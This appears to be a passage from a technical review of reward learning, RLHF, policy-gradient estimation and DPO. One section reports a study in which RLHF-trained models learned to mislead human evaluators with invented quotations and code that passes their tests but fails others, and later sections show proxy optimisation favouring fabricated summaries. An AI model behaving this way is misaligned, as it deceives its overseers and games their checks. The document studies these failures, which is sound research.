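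AI judges are also replacing people in aligning models, not only in comparing algorithms. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found a trend towards language-model judges, synthetic data and simulated users. The reviewed papers justify this on the grounds that human feedback is expensive, slow and unreliable. The Bradley–Terry fit works the same way whoever makes the choices, but with an AI judge the reward model learns the judge's preferences, and people influence the result mainly through the judge's training and instructions.

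### What comparisons can determine

Raters compare outputs only with other outputs for the same prompt. If a developer adds 5 to every score for one prompt, the differences between those scores stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. The data therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. This doesn't matter when training a policy, because the constant changes every policy's expected score by the same amount. But a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't mean the first response is better, and a fixed threshold such as "reject anything below 2" has no clear meaning.

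The distances between scores depend on an assumption about how raters make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions fit the same data when the data are unlimited. If raters make mistakes exactly as the logistic rule predicts, their choices reveal how far apart two outcomes are as well as which is better. For example, a 95% majority indicates a larger gap than a 73% majority. Raters who never make mistakes reveal only the order, because they choose the better outcome 100% of the time whether the gap is large or tiny.

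Comparisons between single summaries, even error-free ones, therefore cannot show whether a fabricated summary is worth 0 or −1. In the earlier example, switching between these two values changed which of two language models was better.

Under the logistic rule, raters' errors disappear as the gap between two outputs grows, but people also misread things or press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to the worse output, so the better one can't win more than 95% of the time. Without the correction, the fitted gap between their scores couldn't exceed about 2.9, however large the real gap was.

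Inferring a reward from behaviour is harder than inferring it from comparisons. Suppose a robot pushes a cup, which stays upright half the time and falls over half the time. A reward of 1 for an upright cup and 0 for a fallen one makes the push worth 0.5 on average, and so does the opposite reward. Robots trained on either reward would push equally often, so watching one can't show which reward it has. On a rubber mat that always keeps the cup upright, the push would be worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

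Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from behaviour may have any average value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. In the original environment the ambiguity is usually harmless, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best behaviour. Comparing clips avoids the cup problem, since the rater sees whether the cup fell, but comparisons still don't constrain the reward for events that never happen during training.

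People's irrationality adds a further ambiguity. Someone who always chooses the padded summary over the accurate one may like padding, or may want accuracy and wrongly treat length as a sign of care. Both explanations fit the same choices, so separating them requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) concludes that favouring the simplest explanation isn't enough. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes depend only on the difference in score between two outputs, not on a bias towards one kind of output. If raters do have a bias towards long summaries, the reward model learns it as a preference, and more data make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

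### Pooling raters who disagree

Choices also depend on facts that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these facts *hidden context* and examine what happens when developers pool the choices anyway. Suppose two groups of raters value outputs A and B as follows:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
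|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.93 |

If every rater always picks the output they value more, A wins 70% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But B has the higher mean value, because a policy that always writes A gives each member of the majority 0.1 points more than B would, and each member of the minority 1 point less.

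This result depends on raters reliably noticing small differences. If they made mistakes at the rate the logistic rule predicts for these values, the majority would choose A only 52% of the time, and the minority would choose B 73% of the time. A would then win about 45% of the comparisons, and B would get the higher score. In this case, the mistake rates reflect how much each group cares. If the minority always chooses B, A gets the higher score only when the majority chooses A more than about 71% of the time.

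Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose the minority values B at 0.1 instead of 1. Raters who always pick the option they value more will make the same choices as before, but B's mean value is now 0.66, below A's 0.70.

They also prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit instead ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. Suppose 55% of raters rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. When only A and B are in the data, A wins 55% of the time and gets the higher score. With C included, A still wins 55% of its comparisons on average, but B wins 45% against A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of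 72.5%. B now has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody likes C best. The reward therefore depends on which outputs the developers choose to show raters.

The fit ranks outputs in the same order as the mean when differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind on every output. It goes wrong when a minority has a special stake in one type of output. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who depend on the money.

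Mean value isn't always a better target. It gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous, and it assumes that a value of 1 is worth the same to every person. Raters can also move a Borda count in their favour by misreporting their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect in real data from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of the pairs, and the one trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The combined model did so in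 25.1%, because its training data didn't include which standard each rater had applied.

Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response and use a value from the bottom of the range. This lowers the score of responses on which the two standards disagree. In the best version, the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher fell to 13.4%, while accuracy in picking the more helpful response to harmless prompts dropped only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers compared scores but did not train a chatbot on them.

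### How well people judge

Disagreement among raters matters more if their choices don't reflect what they value. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether they do. One group of paid online workers rated the quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less. Workers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a standard measure of agreement) than about refusals (0.94), probably because checking a fact takes effort.

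In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models answer more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. Workers judged 1,500 of these outputs, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. Across all outputs, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68.

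The correlation alone proves little, since good answers may also sound more confident. The missed errors are stronger evidence because they show that workers trusted confident answers more than the facts justified. But the researchers relied on their own checks to decide what counted as an error, and they knew what they were looking for. If the result holds generally, a reward model trained on such judgements will learn to reward confidence, much as the judge in the summary example rewards confident detail.

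Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a policy on this kind of reward affects people's ability to judge its outputs. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer-science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

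In place of the evaluators' own judgements, Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, one trained on other people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Students in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available. The correlation between this reward and human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's judgements.

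RLHF barely improved correctness on either task, but evaluators approved the outputs more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

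With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The language model had learned to pick out favourable evidence, invent quotations or other support, and argue consistently for a false conclusion. On the programming task, its code was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others.

The evaluators judged both versions of the model on the same questions, so the change is hard to attribute to them. The size of the effect probably depends on the study's conditions. The evaluators worked alone under a time limit, and the language models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. More time or better tools might reduce the evaluators' errors, which is the aim of recursive reward modelling. But the study shows that training a model on an approximation of human approval can make that approval a worse measure of correctness.

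### Preferences and values in alignment research

Many alignment researchers describe their aim as matching AI systems to human values, though their data are people's preferences. Smart and colleagues examined what theory of value this research assumes. They started from four influential papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and collected 576 papers that cite them. They kept the 94 that treat value alignment as a central subject, and two of the researchers read each one with a list of questions.

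Of the 94 papers surveyed, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Most (82%) use preferences to represent values, while 9% start from principles. Some form of utility maximisation appears in 87%, and 91% don't specify whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers report the number of human raters.

These percentages are rough. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values and 86% of the time on whether it relies on preferences or principles. They agreed 51% of the time, little better than chance, on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, so careful judges can disagree widely even when they have written questions to answer. The four starting papers all concern training on human preferences or feedback, so the papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation isn't surprising,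 because RLHF has utility maximisation built in.

From these findings they argue that researchers who adopt the method commit themselves to a view of values as individual, unchanging and reducible to one scale. That claim goes further than the evidence, because a developer can fit a single score to people's choices and treat it only as a useful approximation. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions is one of the four starting papers. They wrote that their procedure matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

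Even a developer who makes no claim about values has to combine the raters' choices somehow, and a Bradley–Terry fit does this by Borda count whether or not the developer intended it. When a paper doesn't say who the raters were, readers can't tell whose preferences prevailed.

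## Theory: how a judgement without a gradient can train a model

Neither a rater's verdict nor a reward model's score on a finished text gives a gradient with respect to the language model's parameters. Developers instead differentiate the average score, which depends on how often the model writes each text.

### The average of yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose a judge approves the accurate summary from the earlier example and rejects the other three. The reward is then 1 or 0, and the expected reward equals the probability that the model writes the accurate summary, which is 0.10 before training. This probability comes from the softmax function, so a small change in θ changes it slightly, even though the verdict on each summary stays the same.

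Randomness has the same effect in physical tasks. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one parameter, θ. The reward is 1 if θ + w is at least zero and 0 otherwise, where w is Gaussian noise. If the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average reward rises smoothly from 0.50 at θ = 0 to 0.84 at θ = 1. Its slope at θ = 0 is about 0.40, although for any fixed w the reward has zero slope everywhere except at the jump from 0 to 1.

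To find the gradient for a language model, write the expected reward for one prompt as

J(θ) = Σ π(y) · r(y), summed over all outputs y

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y)

Nobody can add this up over every possible text. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

This sum is an average over outputs, weighted by how often the model writes them. A developer can estimate it by sampling a few outputs from the model and averaging r(y) · ∇log π(y) over them. Statisticians call ∇log π(y) the *score function*, which is unrelated to the score a judge assigns. For a language model, log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, and standard software can differentiate it. Every token in a text receives the same weight r(y), including tokens that did not affect the verdict.

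*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the same formula through queueing theory, option pricing and reinforcement learning, where it is still called REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave it. The paper also describes a case where the formula fails. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ averages θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the formula gives −1/2. The formula can only reweight outcomes that are already possible, and here a change in θ makes new outcomes possible. Language models avoid this problem because softmax gives every token some probability. Mohamed and colleagues cover only continuous distributions, but *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the estimate is also *unbiased*, or correct on average, for discrete choices.

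### One exact step on the four summaries

With only four outputs, the whole sum is easy to compute. Give each summary i its own adjustable number, or *logit*, zᵢ, and let softmax turn the four logits into probabilities. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to zᵢ is 1 − π(i) if y is summary i, and −π(i) otherwise. Substituting this into the formula gives

∂J/∂zᵢ = π(i) · [r(i) − J]

The push on each logit is the summary's probability times the gap between its score and the mean score, which is 0.422. The last column shows the probabilities after one step with a step size of 1:

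| Summary | Base probability | Score minus mean | Push on logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.100 | +0.478 | +0.048 | 0.107 |
| Vague | 0.550 | −0.022 | −0.012 | 0.552 |
| Padded | 0.340 | −0.122 | −0.041 | 0.331 |
| Fabricated | 0.010 | +0.578 | +0.006 | 0.010 |

The mean proxy score rises from 0.422 to 0.426, and the mean true value from 0.443 to 0.449. The vague summary becomes slightly more common even though its logit falls, because the padded summary's logit falls further.

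This calculation doesn't use the judge's slope. The four scores could come from a neural network, a person or a program that counts spelling mistakes, and the step would be the same. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) rely on this in *Learning to Present* to train a language model to make slide presentations. Their reward combines rule-based checks on the slides with verdicts from another company's language model, which they can query but not differentiate. In their derivation, they differentiate only the log-probability and multiply the result by the reward.

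A single step barely changes the probability of a rare output. The fabricated summary has the highest score but the smallest push, because the model writes it only once in a hundred attempts. Its probability rises from 1.00% to 1.02%, so the judge's serious error does almost no harm in this step. The same effect also limits excellent rare outputs. If the model wrote a perfect summary once in a million attempts, its push would be less than a millionth.

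Giving each output its own logit is a simplification. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so an update that changes the probability of one text also changes the probabilities of similar texts. A rare output can become more common because it resembles a frequent one.

### Noise and baselines

In practice, a developer sees only the outputs the model happens to write. A batch of eight summaries has a 43% chance of not including the accurate one. Single-sample estimates of the push on the accurate summary's logit average 0.048, but their standard deviation is 0.25. Averaging about 28 samples reduces the typical error to the size of the push.

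The usual remedy is to subtract a fixed number, the *baseline*, from every score. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and ∇log π(y) therefore averages to zero, but it can greatly reduce the noise. With the mean score of 0.422 as the baseline, the standard deviation halves to 0.13, and seven samples are enough for the same accuracy.

Baselines matter even more because comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If the reward model added 5 to all four scores, the exact step would be the same, but without a baseline the developer would need about 1,350 samples instead of 28. Subtracting the new mean would bring the number back to seven.

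Nobody knows the mean score exactly, so it has to be estimated. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, takes the average of several outputs written for the same prompt. As Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam set it out, each output k in the group receives an *advantage*

Aₖ = (Rₖ − group mean) / group standard deviation

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a group contains one accurate summary, two vague ones and one padded one, with scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.23, so the advantages are about +1.7, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.9. Training makes the accurate summary more likely and the other three less likely.

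Each output's own score is part of the group mean, which shrinks the average gradient slightly but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because a group whose scores differ by 0.01 then counts as much as one whose scores differ by 0.9. With groups of two, the size that Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam used, the better output receives an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. If the two presentations are equally good, random variation in the judge's scores determines which one the update reinforces. Their reward combines six components, three of them nearly free of such variation, and they estimate that this reduces the noise from about 0.10 for a single language-model verdict to about 0.03. If every output in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

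Generating text is slow, so developers often use each batch of it for several updates. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) and GRPO multiply the advantage for each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective.

### Differentiating through the reward

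Score-function gradients need many samples because a reward shows how good an output was without showing how to change it. A *pathwise gradient* uses the reward's slope to supply this direction. The developer first writes the random output as a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise. A robot's motor command, for example, might be y = μ + σε, where the policy sets μ and σ, and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The chain rule then gives the gradient for each sample:

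∇r = (slope of r with respect to y) × (slope of y with respect to θ)

This requires both the reward and the process that produces the output to be differentiable. If that process includes a robot moving through a simulated room, the developer has to differentiate the physics as well. When only the reward is not differentiable, Jaeger and Geiger describe a common substitute, which is to train a network to predict the reward and then follow the network's gradient. The policy then improves the predicted reward, and the actual reward improves only to the extent that the prediction is accurate.

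Neither estimator always has the lower variance. Mohamed and colleagues compared them on simple functions of a Gaussian variable x with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. For (x − 3)², the gradient with respect to the mean has a variance of 4 with the pathwise method and 87 with the score-function method without a baseline. For cos(5x), which is smooth but oscillates rapidly, the variances are about 12.5 and 0.5, respectively. The pathwise estimate's variance increases as the function's slopes become steeper, while the score-function estimate's variance depends on the size of the function's values.

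Suh and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated physical systems. They proved a bound on the variance of the score-function estimate that grows with the number of time steps and control inputs but doesn't depend on the slopes. Pathwise gradients worked better when a simulated block pushed another through a soft spring, but score-function gradients worked better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. The pathwise variance also came to exceed the score-function variance over long runs of a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which small changes in the slope multiply at every step.

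Discontinuities cause a worse problem, because they make the pathwise estimate wrong on average. In the one-parameter example, the slope of the step is zero for practically every value of the noise, so the pathwise estimate is zero with no variance, although the true slope is 0.40. Multiplying each reward by its noise value w, as the score-function formula requires here, gives the correct 0.40 on average.

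Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes this error in theory but often not in practice. Suppose the sampled slope is 1,000 with a probability of 0.001 and zero otherwise. Its average is 1, but about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. The estimate from such a batch is zero and looks precise, so a developer can't detect the error by checking how much the samples vary. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. In one of their tests, a paddle had to bounce a ball towards a target. A controller trained with pathwise gradients still missed many balls, whereas one trained with score-function gradients worked from a range of starting positions.

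Suh and colleagues therefore proposed mixing the two estimates and giving the score-function estimate more weight when they disagree. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed that discontinuities can bias a mixture based on variance alone. They also tested three standard robot-control tasks, two of them with contacts made 10 and 50 times stiffer than in earlier work. On these tasks, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its measured variance at every time step was enough without a check for discontinuities. This suggests that bias is a problem near jumps, but that variance was the bigger obstacle in ordinary simulated robotics. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, compared pathwise gradients with PPO on tasks chosen for their smooth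 rewards and predictable physics, which favour the pathwise method.

### Making the choice of a token differentiable

A sampled token changes only in jumps, so no exact pathwise gradient exists for it, as Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues explain in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026). One exact way to sample a token is to add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to every logit and pick the token with the largest total. The *Gumbel-softmax* method instead divides the totals by a *temperature* τ and applies softmax, which gives a blend of tokens. Suppose a model gives "rose", "fell" and "stalled" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.3. "Fell" has the largest total, so ordinary sampling would choose it. At τ = 1, the blend is 34% "rose", 50% "fell" and 16% "stalled". At τ = 0.1, it is 2% "rose" and 98% "fell".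 The blend varies smoothly with the logits, so a developer can differentiate through it and through a reward model that accepts blends as input.

Training on blends of tokens introduces bias, because it improves the expected reward of blends, which the model will never write in use. Lowering the temperature makes the blends more like real tokens but brings back the steep ramp. Gourevitch and colleagues explain that the gradients then tend to vanish or become unstable.

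*Straight-through estimation* gives the reward model the real token instead of a blend, then calculates the gradient as if that token were a smooth function of the logits. This gradient is unbiased when the reward is linear in its input, but can otherwise be wrong. The true gradient depends only on the scores of real texts, while these methods use the reward model's slope between texts. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that two functions can agree on every real text and still have different slopes.

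Straight-through estimation can even give a gradient with the wrong sign. Suppose a model must write "yes", with a reward of 1, or "no", with a reward of 0, and currently writes "yes" 20% of the time. Let x be the share of "yes" in a blend of the two answers. The function x − 3x(1 − x) gives both real answers the correct reward, but its slope is −2 at "no" and 4 at "yes". The true gradient with respect to the logit of "yes" is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. Straight-through estimation replaces the 1 with the average slope at the sampled answers, which is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8. Its gradient is therefore −0.128, and training on it makes the correct answer less likely. ReinMax, a refinement of this method, is exact for quadratic functions and would recover 0.16 here, but a reward model is far more complicated than a quadratic.

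*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applies Gumbel-softmax to language-model alignment and argues that, under mild conditions, its gradient variance is never higher than REINFORCE's. The cosine example above shows that a smooth reward isn't enough to guarantee this. Nel's measurements, from steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, don't support the claim either. The gradient variance was 0.050 for REINFORCE and 68.44 for plain Gumbel-softmax. The Gumbel-softmax variance fell to 0.003 only when Nel added straight-through estimation.

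### What a surrogate loss guarantees

A surrogate loss, such as the hinge loss, leads to ordinary gradient descent without any sampling of outputs. Its justification is *calibration*, the subject of the 2006 paper by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. A surrogate is calibrated if minimising its average for each input separately gives the same prediction as minimising the number of errors. Suppose 70% of people label a certain message as spam. The average hinge loss for a score z is

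0.7 · max(0, 1 − z) + 0.3 · max(0, 1 + z)

The hinge loss is lowest at z = 1, so the prediction is "spam", which also gives the fewest errors. The logistic loss is lowest at z = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which gives the same prediction and can also be used to recover the 70%. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe prove that a convex loss of this kind is calibrated exactly when it has a downward slope at z = 0.

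They also show how a small excess in the surrogate limits the excess in errors. For the hinge loss, the gap between a classifier's error rate and the lowest rate any function could achieve is no larger than the corresponding gap in average hinge loss. In the earlier example with 100 points, an unrestricted classifier could label every point correctly with zero hinge loss. The reversed linear rule has an average hinge loss of 0.945 and an error rate of 0.90. These values satisfy the guarantee, but a developer who minimises the hinge loss over linear rules will still get this rule.

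The same limitation explains the earlier Borda count example, in which 55% of raters preferred A to B but adding C to the data gave B the higher score. The Bradley–Terry loss is calibrated for each pair taken separately, so with only A and B it would put A first. But a reward model gives each output a single score, and no three scores can match the raters' choices on all three pairs, so the fit is a compromise.

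Calibration concerns only errors against the labels, so it does not correct biases in the raters' choices. The guarantee also covers only inputs like those in the training data, and it assumes that gradient descent reaches a loss close to the minimum, which has not been proved for large neural networks.

### From the KL penalty to direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the whole of RLHF into one surrogate loss. It starts from the objective with the KL penalty, for a single prompt:

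Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective, and combining the logarithms, leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by an exponential factor that grows with the score. With the proxy scores of the four summaries and β = 0.5, π* writes the accurate summary 24.0% of the time, the vague one 48.5%, the padded one 24.6% and the fabricated one 2.9%.

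A developer can't compute π* directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. DPO avoids Z by using the equation for r(y) in the opposite direction. Any policy π is the optimum for some reward, namely

r(y) = β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. If a rater chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss becomes

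−log σ( β · log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β · log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

where σ is the logistic function. Every term is a probability that the language model can compute, so gradient descent can minimise the loss directly. On the summaries, the policy with β = 0.5 gives the accurate one an implied lead over the vague one of 0.5 × log(0.240/0.100) − 0.5 × log(0.485/0.550), or 0.5. This is exactly the gap between their proxy scores.

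The rater's verdict is used only to choose which output is y⁺. Unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't need the policy to generate new outputs during training. But as Nel notes, methods like DPO need pairs of outputs and can't directly use an arbitrary reward, such as the score from a classifier or a rule.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only if the policy can represent π* and the comparisons determine all the scores. With limited data, the DPO loss constrains only the ratios between the probabilities of compared responses. Suppose raters have compared only the accurate summary with the vague one. If both probabilities halve, from 24.0% to 12.0% and from 48.5% to 24.3%, the loss doesn't change. The freed 36 percentage points go to summaries that nobody has judged, possibly including the fabricated one. RLHF would at least use the reward model to score that summary whenever the policy wrote it, though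 the score may be wrong.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a judge, scoring a response y by β · log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. This score is called an *implicit reward*. An ordinary, *explicit* reward model computes its score with an extra layer on top of the language model's internal representation of the text. Several researchers had found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones, even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

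One suggested explanation was that an implicit reward model has the harder task, because raising the reward of a correct answer also means making the model more likely to generate it. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148. A model that generated a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one while generating correct answers in only about 148 of a billion attempts.

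They tested this on the problem from Leike and colleagues' analogy, which is to find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. In this version, the route also had to return to the start. The implicit reward model could not produce a single valid route, but it picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on specific words. When training raises an explicit reward model's score for one response, it changes the scores of other responses according to how similar their internal representations are to that response's, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. An implicit reward is built from next-token probabilities, which must sum to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though the two words mean the same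 here. In a simplified setting with fixed representations and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model does no better than chance on tokens absent from its training data. An explicit one can still rank those tokens correctly if the representations are well organised.

An experiment showed how strong the effect can be. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate. Accuracy that far below 50% means the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrased disagreement, which fits the account of competing tokens better than a simple failure to learn.

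The differences were smaller in more realistic tests. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models on general chat data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit models did better on new chat responses and on responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds, so their sensitivity to wording doesn't mean their judgement is poorer in general.

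The tests also measured how well the models rank responses, but developers mostly use DPO to train models to write them. A policy that ranks a paraphrase incorrectly may still write a good answer in its own words. Poor ranking matters more directly when developers use the implicit reward to select among outputs or to label new comparisons for further training.

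## Theory: what optimising a proxy does to the intended goal

With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. For the four summaries, a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty, gives these policies:

| β | Accurate | Vague | Padded | Fabricated | Mean true value | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 10.0% | 55.0% | 34.0% | 1.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
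| 0.2 | 56.0% | 25.3% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 75.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 20.6% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 57.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 0.06 | 0.99 |

As β falls, the true value peaks at about 0.78, near β = 0.12, and then collapses while the proxy score keeps rising. This happens because optimisation shifts probability from vague to accurate summaries faster than from accurate to fabricated ones. It multiplies the odds of the accurate summary against the vague one by exp(0.5/β), but the odds of the fabricated summary against the accurate one by only exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.1 these factors are 148 and 2.7. While vague and padded summaries remain, most of their probability goes to the accurate one. Once they are gone, the proxy score can rise only by replacing accurate summaries with fabricated ones. Accurate and fabricated summaries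 become equally likely at β = 0.043.

The proxy score does not show when performance on the intended goal starts to fall. Researchers have measured curves of this shape in trained language models, but a single example shows only that this collapse can happen. Several theorems address when it must happen.

### Goals with a part missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes a world to maximise an incomplete proxy for what a person wants. The world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

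Their example is a system that recommends content. The person values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, a total of 17.6, and its proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As it moves resources evenly towards those two, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

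The loss stops there because, with squares, pushing an attribute below zero frees no further resources. The main theorem concerns worlds in which cutting an attribute always frees resources for the others. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation of the proxy ends below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given utility must form a compact set). This condition holds, for instance, when utility and resource use each add up across attributes, the resources needed for a further unit of an attribute never approach zero, and each further unit yields less and less utility for the resources it uses.

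The theorem doesn't establish how soon the loss arrives, and the loss may be mild if the omitted attributes can't fall very far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up help. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, though nobody knows how to enforce this for a long and partly unknown list of attributes. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy with one built on whatever currently matters most relative to the resources needed to increase it. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

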